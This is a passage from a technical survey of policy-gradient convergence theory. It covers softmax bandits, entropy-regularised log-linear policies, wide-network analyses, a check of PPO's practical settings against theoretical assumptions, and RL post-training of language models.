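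- The vector from the worst arm's features to the middle arm's has a positive inner product with the vector from the worst arm's features to the best arm's. Raising the middle arm above the worst then raises the best arm above the worst as well.

The inner product is 12 in the third row of the table and −4 in the fourth. Whenever it is negative and the first condition holds, the paper constructs a starting point from which gradient ascent fails at any constant step size. The second row violates the first condition. Its logits are −2θ₂, θ₂, −θ₁ and 2θ₁. Ranking the 9 above the 8 requires θ₂ < 0, and ranking the 7 above the 6 requires θ₁ < 0, but these signs put the 7 above the 8.

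With more arms, a similar inner-product condition must hold for every triple of one better arm and two worse ones. A table always satisfies it. Under these conditions, the one-sample algorithm also converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The paper's 1/T rate for small learning rates also assumes that the average of 1/c² over runs is finite, where c is again the smallest probability of the best arm during training.

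Checking the conditions requires knowing the order of the rewards. In an MDP, the order of the action-values can change as the policy changes in other states, and extending the result to MDPs is still an open problem.

### An entropy bonus with continuous actions

Chen and colleagues study full MDPs, whose state and action spaces may be continuous. With an entropy bonus of temperature τ, they extend the geometric convergence of the tabular case to certain log-linear policies.

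Their realizability condition is that for every policy with bounded log-probabilities, the Q-values (bonuses included) are a linear function of the features plus a term that depends only on the state. The softmax ignores such a term. So for each policy π there is a parameter vector θ(π) whose softmax policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), and the gradient is

∇V(ρ) = τ/(1−γ) × F × (θ(π) − θ),

where F is the Fisher information matrix averaged over the visited states. If F is invertible, the gradient vanishes only when the policy equals its own softened policy-iteration step, and such a policy is optimal for the objective with the bonus.

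A geometric rate also requires the smallest eigenvalue of F to stay away from zero, which could fail if θ grew without limit. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a condition on the features. In every state, and for every direction u, the actions that maximise u · φ(s,a) must have probability zero under a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. When θ is very large, the policy then concentrates on a tiny set of actions, and the entropy penalty becomes arbitrarily large. Gradient ascent never lowers the objective, so θ stays bounded.

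Reasonable features can violate the condition. One example has actions between 0 and 1 and four "hat" features, each of which peaks at 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 and falls linearly to zero at the neighbouring points. Weights proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1) give every action in the middle third the same, highest logit. As θ grows in this direction, the policy approaches the uniform distribution on that third, and the penalty approaches log 3 instead of infinity. Trigonometric features satisfy the condition. Linear MDPs do not, but a second version of the theorem covers nonnegative features that sum to 1, such as Bernstein polynomials.

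Neither version covers a finite set of actions, because some action is always a maximiser and has positive probability, so the theorem does not include the tabular result as a special case. It also concerns exact gradients followed in continuous time, and its rate depends on the initial parameters. Unlike the tabular theorems, it puts no condition on the start distribution, because with these features the actions in any one state give information about all the parameters that affect the policy.

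### Very wide neural networks

The first global guarantees for neural policies, from 2019 and 2020, work by making the network behave like a linear model. Consider a network with m neurons per layer, random initial weights θ₀ and an output scaled down by √m. If m is huge, tiny changes to all the weights together can change the output substantially, and over such small distances

f(s,a; θ) ≈ f(s,a; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(s,a; θ₀).

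The right-hand side is linear in θ, so the policy is nearly log-linear, with the network's initial gradients as its features. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* that a variant of PPO converges to an optimal policy at a sublinear rate. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) compared two updates for two-layer networks in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*. The neural natural policy gradient reaches a global optimum at a sublinear rate, while the plain neural policy gradient reaches a stationary point, which is optimal if the actor and critic networks can represent enough functions. In their proofs, the actor and critic have the same architecture and random initial weights, so both use the same features and the actor's updates can follow the critic's estimates.

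*Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (Fu, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the approach to deep networks. In each iteration, the actor network fits a weighted sum of its old logits and the critic's Q-values. The critic network then fits the reward plus the discounted value of the next state-action pair, using its own previous estimate of that value. The algorithm projects both sets of weights back into a ball around θ₀. After K iterations the average gap is of order 1/√K, the same order as in the NPG bound above with exact Q-values.

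The assumptions are strong. For any policy and any critic in the class, the exact target of the critic's regression must also be a network in the class. Any sequence of policies must also produce state distributions with bounded ratios to the optimal policy's stationary distribution, whereas D involves only the comparator's own visits.

The required network and sample sizes are also impractically large. The width and the number of regression steps per iteration both grow like K⁶, where K is the number of iterations, and the required width also contains the 42nd power of the depth. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 iterations, and so a width of about 10¹² before constants. A depth of 3 multiplies this width by about 10²⁰. The total number of samples is of order ε⁻¹⁴ for a gap of ε, so halving the gap multiplies it by 16,384. With linear features,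 the same algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, or ε⁻² if it reuses a fixed dataset.

The features of such a wide network are the random gradients at θ₀, and training only reweights them. Networks of ordinary width change their internal features as they learn, so the linear approximation does not describe them. The approximation also improves slowly with width. In the bound of Fu and colleagues, halving the squared error from the approximation takes 64 times as many neurons per layer.

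Mean-field analysis describes an infinitely wide layer as a probability distribution over neurons. Each neuron's weights can move far from their initial values, so the features are not fixed. *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (2020) uses this analysis, but only for one hidden layer.

Newer work still relies on the linear approximation. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) analyses a multilayer critic for problems that limit a cost as well as maximise reward. It again keeps the critic's weights in a ball around their initial values and replaces the network's output with a linear function of those weights.

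## Checking a deep reinforcement learning algorithm against the assumptions

The published settings of proximal policy optimization (PPO) are detailed enough to check against each of the theorems' conditions. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained it for one million steps on each of seven simulated robot tasks. The policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, such as the torque at each joint. A separate network estimates state values.

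Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The policy acts for 2,048 steps, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of every action taken.
2. The algorithm splits these transitions into 32 minibatches of 64 and makes one update on each.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has gone through the data ten times, then collects new data.

One round contains 320 updates, and one million steps allow about 488 rounds, or 156,000 updates.

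Let u be the probability of a recorded action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. (For continuous actions, both are densities.) Each update tries to increase the minibatch average of

min(u × Â, clip(u, 0.8, 1.2) × Â),

where Â is the estimated advantage and clip(u, 0.8, 1.2) moves u to the nearest value in that range. If Â is positive, raising u above 1.2 gains nothing more. If Â is negative, lowering u below 0.8 gains nothing more. This objective is the clipped surrogate.

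### Condition by condition

| Condition in the theorems | PPO's setting | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts cover the states that an optimal policy visits | Every episode starts near one pose | Violated | The mismatch coefficient gives no bound |
| Updates follow the gradient of the value | Clipped surrogate | Approximately met early in a round | Bias grows as the policy moves |
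| Step size at most (1−γ)³/8 | 0.0003 instead of 0.000000125 | Violated | An update can lower the value |
| Data come from the current policy | 320 updates on the same data | Violated after the first update | Later gradients are biased |
| Advantages are exact or unbiased | Learned critic, λ = 0.95 | Approximately met at best | Critic errors steer the policy |
| Plain or natural gradient steps | Adam optimiser | Violated | The update direction differs from the gradient |
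| The policy is a table or a class closed under policy improvement | Small neural network | Violated | A stationary point can be suboptimal |

The robots start upright with small random variations, so no episode starts in the middle of a fast run. This matters less than on the 600-state chain because the robots earn reward for forward movement at every step.

At the start of a round, the probability ratio u is 1 for every action, so clipping has no effect and the first update uses an ordinary policy-gradient estimate, apart from the missing discount weights. As the policy changes, the surrogate objective still uses the advantages and state distribution of the policy that collected the data.

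PPO's step size is 2,400 times the theoretical limit at γ = 0.99, but the two step sizes multiply different quantities. The theorem's step size multiplies the gradient. With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, an update can change a logit by at most 0.0003, and usually changes it by far less. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a weight can move by about 0.0003 per update even when its gradient is tiny. The policy network for Hopper, a one-legged robot, has about 5,000 weights that move together, so its output can change much more than a single logit would.

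With a tabular softmax policy and exact gradients, Adam would largely cancel the factors d(s) and π(a|s), which cause the plateaus of softmax gradient ascent, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In a neural network, each weight affects many states and actions, so this division does not cancel the factors for individual actions.

PPO computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which sums temporal-difference errors from the current step onward, weighting the error k steps ahead by (γλ)^k. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights sum to about 17, compared with an effective horizon of 100 steps. Rewards more than about 17 steps ahead therefore enter mainly through the critic.

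Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, found a side effect of stopping this sum at the end of an episode. GAE is an average of estimators that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ with each extra step. When the sum stops, the weight of all the missing estimators goes to the longest one available. Ten steps before the end, that estimator gets a weight of 0.63, compared with 0.03 under the original formula. Rescaling the available weights to add up to 1 reduces it to 0.08. In 20 runs per method on Lunar Lander, where the last actions before landing matter most, the rescaled version learned substantially faster.

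### Measurements of the gradient, the critic and the reward landscape

Between 2018 and 2020, three large studies measured how PPO and its relatives behaved on simulated robots. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs. They measured its cosine similarity to estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual batch size. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

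The similarity was low, sometimes zero or negative, although the agents kept improving. It fell further as training progressed and was lower on the harder Humanoid task. One reason is that 2,000 pairs may come from as few as two full episodes, so they are far from independent. A weakly correlated estimate can still raise the reward if the steps are small, because errors from different rounds partly cancel. Sampled gradient ascent on a bandit also relies on this cancellation.

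On the walking task Walker2d, PPO's critic closely matched its training targets, but its values were off by about 50% when compared with actual returns. A good fit does not show that the values are right, because PPO builds the targets partly from the critic's previous estimates. Agents trained without a baseline still did far worse, earning little more than a tenth as much reward. Errors in the baseline do not change the average gradient, but GAE also uses the critic's values in place of later rewards, and errors there bias the gradient.

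Ilyas and colleagues also varied the policy along the direction of an update and measured the true reward. The reward changed smoothly when they used enough samples but looked jagged with the usual number. Early in training, the surrogate objective and the true reward rose in roughly the same directions. Later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. For PPO, this happened even with several orders of magnitude more samples, so noise was not the only cause.

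### Which parts of PPO produce its results

Clipping looked essential in the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged them over 21 runs. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on policy change.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine extra techniques in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper mentioned briefly or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. They removed them from PPO and added them to its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which directly limits the average KL divergence between successive policies.

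| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| Unclipped PPO, tuned extras | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Each figure comes from at least 80 agents, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±6% or less. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extras matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The table supports this on Walker2d and Hopper, but on Humanoid, TRPO with extras beats PPO with extras by 28%, while the extras improve PPO by only 20%.

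PPO without clipping came close to the standard version on Hopper and Humanoid but not on Walker2d. The unclipped version used policy learning rates five to eight times lower than the clipped one, so smaller steps may have partly made up for the lack of clipping. The clipped versions did not keep u within its limits, although the average KL divergence stayed small. The objective removes the incentive to go beyond 1.2, but nothing pulls the policy back if an update for other transitions pushes u past that point.

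Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents on five tasks, with settings chosen randomly around a configuration close to PPO's defaults. PPO's objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth, while plain policy gradient did worse on all five. They attribute this to data reuse. Several passes over the data were crucial for learning from few samples, and plain policy gradient does not correct for how the policy changes during those passes.

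These studies used small networks and tasks of one or two million steps, so their rankings may not hold for larger systems. In 2026, Döring and colleagues wrote that PPO's decisive practical advantages were still hard to identify.

### Proofs about PPO itself

Döring and colleagues treat PPO as ordinary policy gradient with extra updates on old data. They prove that the surrogate's bias is at most R times the distance between the current parameters and those that collected the data. If G bounds the length of the surrogate gradient and η is the step size, the parameters have moved by at most ηeG after e updates, so the bias is at most RηeG. Averaging its square over a round of K updates gives the second term of their bound for exact gradients. After C rounds, the smallest squared gradient seen so far is at most

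2Δ₀/(ηCK) + η²(K−1)(2K−1)R²G²/6,

where Δ₀ is the initial distance from the best achievable value.

The first term shrinks as K grows because each extra update makes progress without new data, and the second grows roughly like K². Reusing data therefore helps when the step size is too small. With the best step size and one update per round, the bound shrinks like 1/C, but if the round length is tuned for a small step size, it shrinks only like C^(−2/3). A second theorem covers sampled data in reshuffled minibatches.

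Both theorems guarantee only a nearly stationary point. They assume finitely many actions and a bounded gradient of log π, but the gradient for a Gaussian policy grows without limit as actions get further from the mean. They also replace Adam with plain gradient steps and assume well-behaved advantage estimates. Döring and colleagues call all the constants huge.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the critic in its analysis. With suitable schedules, its bounds on the squared policy gradient and the critic's error shrink like T^(−2/5) after T updates. The proof requires that the critic can represent the true values and that every relevant action probability stays above a positive lower bound. An optimal deterministic policy violates the second condition. Su and colleagues state that the result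 does not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

Their bound also contains a floor that falls only if the policy changes less in each round. One part of this floor is 8G²A²κ(1+√H)², where G now bounds the length of ∇log π, A bounds the advantages, κ is the KL divergence allowed within a round and H is the episode length. In the original PPO experiments, the first update on Hopper had a KL divergence of about 0.02. For episodes of 1,000 steps, this part is then 170 × G²A². Their objective is the average reward per step, so the squared gradient cannot exceed G²A², and a bound this large gives no information. This part falls below G²A² only if κ is below about 0.0001.

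Proofs of global optimality exist for modified versions of PPO. The proofs for very wide networks rely on a linear approximation of the network. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) proves convergence in the limit for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, and a rate of 1/√T for the best of T neural policies. The clipping range affects only the constant in that rate. But unlike standard PPO, the algorithm in the paper first computes an improved policy by mirror descent, the family of methods that includes NPG, and then fits the network to that policy by regression.

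### Whether the NPG rate explains PPO and TRPO

Li and colleagues write that their lower bound for softmax gradient ascent sheds light on the "practical superiority of NPG-based algorithms such as PPO" and TRPO. They warn against comparing upper bounds. Their own reasoning is better because it compares a lower bound for softmax gradient ascent with an upper bound for natural policy gradient (NPG).

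For TRPO the connection is direct, since its step follows the natural gradient, scaled to meet the KL limit. PPO never computes a Fisher matrix, but its objective can have a similar effect. One example is the three-armed bandit with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and the slow start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). If a tabular policy fully maximises the expected clipped surrogate in each round, with exact advantages, the best arm always has the largest advantage, so its probability rises by at least 20% per round and passes ½ within 22 rounds. NPG with step size 2/5 needed 41 updates, and plain gradient ascent needed 7,600.

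But real PPO takes gradient steps on the surrogate instead of maximising it fully. With a tabular policy, the first step is the same as in plain gradient ascent, including the factor π(a|s) that slows updates to rare actions. With few or small steps per round, the plateau would return.

The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations either. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that plain policy gradient did worse than PPO, but it also handled repeated data badly. On Walker2d, PPO without the extras did no better than TRPO without them, and TRPO is much closer to NPG. Li and colleagues' proof needs far more states than any table could hold. The NPG rate assumes exact advantages, while Ilyas and colleagues measured a critic that was off by half. The NPG rate describes one benefit that PPO and TRPO may have, but these experiments leave open how much of their success it explains.

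### Language models as softmax bandits

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a softmax over its vocabulary. When developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the reward typically arrives once, after the complete response. We can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, with many states and one decision in each.

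This setting meets more of the theorems' conditions than robot control does. The policy is a softmax, there is no long horizon, and the developers choose the prompts, so the policy does not influence which states come up. The main risk is that the optimal action has a small probability, which can be the case from the start of training when responses are long. If each of 1,000 tokens has probability 0.99, that exact response has probability of about 0.00004, although many other responses may be equally correct.

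When rewards are 0 or 1, a batch without a correct response gives no gradient. If the model solves a prompt with probability 0.01 and generates 16 responses to it, there is an 85% chance that all of them are wrong.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient ascent can still reach the plateau from a good initial model. The paper measures a model's coverage as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response. For any error ε up to 1/64, it constructs a one-prompt bandit with an initial coverage of at most 6, which means the optimal response starts with a probability of at least 1/6. Plain gradient ascent with exact gradients first lowers that probability to about exp(−k/√ε), for some constant k, even though the expected reward rises throughout. Recovery then takes a number of updates proportional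 to the inverse of the lowered probability. If k were 1, the probability would fall to 1 in 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and to about 1 in 5 × 10¹³ for ε = 0.001. Yet 20 samples from the initial model would include an optimal response with a probability of at least 97%.

A KL penalty for moving away from the initial model does not remove the problem. A weak penalty acts only after the coverage has collapsed, and a strong one prevents the model from improving enough. Huang and colleagues instead apply a strong penalty relative to the latest policy, and reset this reference policy after each round of updates. If every round reached its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to

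π₀(y|x) × exp(t × η × r(x,y)),

where π₀ is the initial model, r is the reward of response y to prompt x, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. This is the NPG update for a bandit. The error is then at most log(initial coverage)/(ηt). With a coverage of 6 and η = 1, it is below 0.01 after 180 rounds.

They also prove a polynomial bound when each round is only approximately optimal. The algorithm is a version of PPO without clipping, for softmax policies with fixed features, and the reward must be exactly linear in those features. For an error of 0.01, a coverage of 6 and a feature scale of 1, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁰ updates, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. The bound also allows the probability ratio u to reach about 3,000, far above PPO's clipping limit of 1.2. In their analysis, clipping reduces the noise from large ratios but does not directly speed up optimisation.

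In a simulation with exact gradients on a variant of their hard bandit, resetting the reference every 100 updates avoided the plateau. According to Huang and colleagues, a related problem had already been reported in 2025 by the developers of ProRL, a training method for language models. They found that a penalty relative to a fixed reference can dominate the objective and slow learning, and they also reset the reference periodically.

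### Falling entropy

During such training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities often falls very low, which researchers call entropy collapse. *UloRL* (2025) measured a steady fall in three models. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the main cause is the updates for tokens with positive advantages, and models whose entropy collapses more are also less well calibrated.

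The softmax explains much of this. Raising the logit of token a changes the entropy H at the rate

−π(a) × (log π(a) + H),

which is negative only if π(a) is above exp(−H). Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The threshold is then 0.72, so reinforcing the first token lowers the entropy and reinforcing the second raises it. A model mostly generates tokens that it already considers likely, so rewarding its correct responses usually lowers the entropy. *UloRL* tested this by leaving out tokens in correct responses whose probability already exceeded a high threshold, and the entropy then rose during training.

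Simple remedies have had limited success. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Cui and colleagues that an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient does not prevent the collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that generating responses at a higher temperature delays the collapse but does not stop it.

Entropy can fall because training is succeeding. If each prompt has one best response, the optimal policy has zero entropy, and successful gradient ascent approaches it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns, however, that the loss of exploration may lead to local optima. Telling the two cases apart requires tracking the probability of a correct response on prompts that the initial model could sometimes solve. If that probability falls while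 the average reward rises, the model is losing the coverage that later learning needs.

### Tabular predictions in practice

Researchers have observed PPO committing early to an inferior action on small problems. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) describes three failures of the clipped objective. In one, a bad update moves a Gaussian policy outside the range of actions that earn any reward, and the policy does not recover. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) summarises another of the three, which affects softmax policies with many actions. If the learner samples some useless actions and a mediocre one before it has tried the best, PPO makes the mediocre action more likely and stops exploring. Sampled NPG fails on bandits in the same way.

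*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) links premature convergence to the form of PPO's objective. It replaces the probability ratio with the ordinary policy-gradient objective, clipped in a similar way, and reports consistently better results than PPO in continuous control.

The initial policy matters in deep networks, as it does in softmax bandits. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that dividing the initial weights of the policy's last layer by 100 improved the score on Humanoid by 66%. With such small weights, the initial actions hardly depend on the state, so the policy starts without an arbitrary preference in each state. An initial standard deviation of 0.5, for actions between −1 and 1, worked best on four of the five tasks, so more randomness did not always help.

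The evidence for plateaus is weaker. Exact-gradient simulations show them clearly, and the slow recovery of Mei and Osband's mistrained digit classifier is consistent with them. But in an ordinary training run, a flat learning curve can also result from a poor critic, noisy gradients, a limited network or a lack of exploration. Attributing it to a softmax plateau requires evidence that a better action exists, that its probability is very small, and that learning speeds up when that probability is raised.
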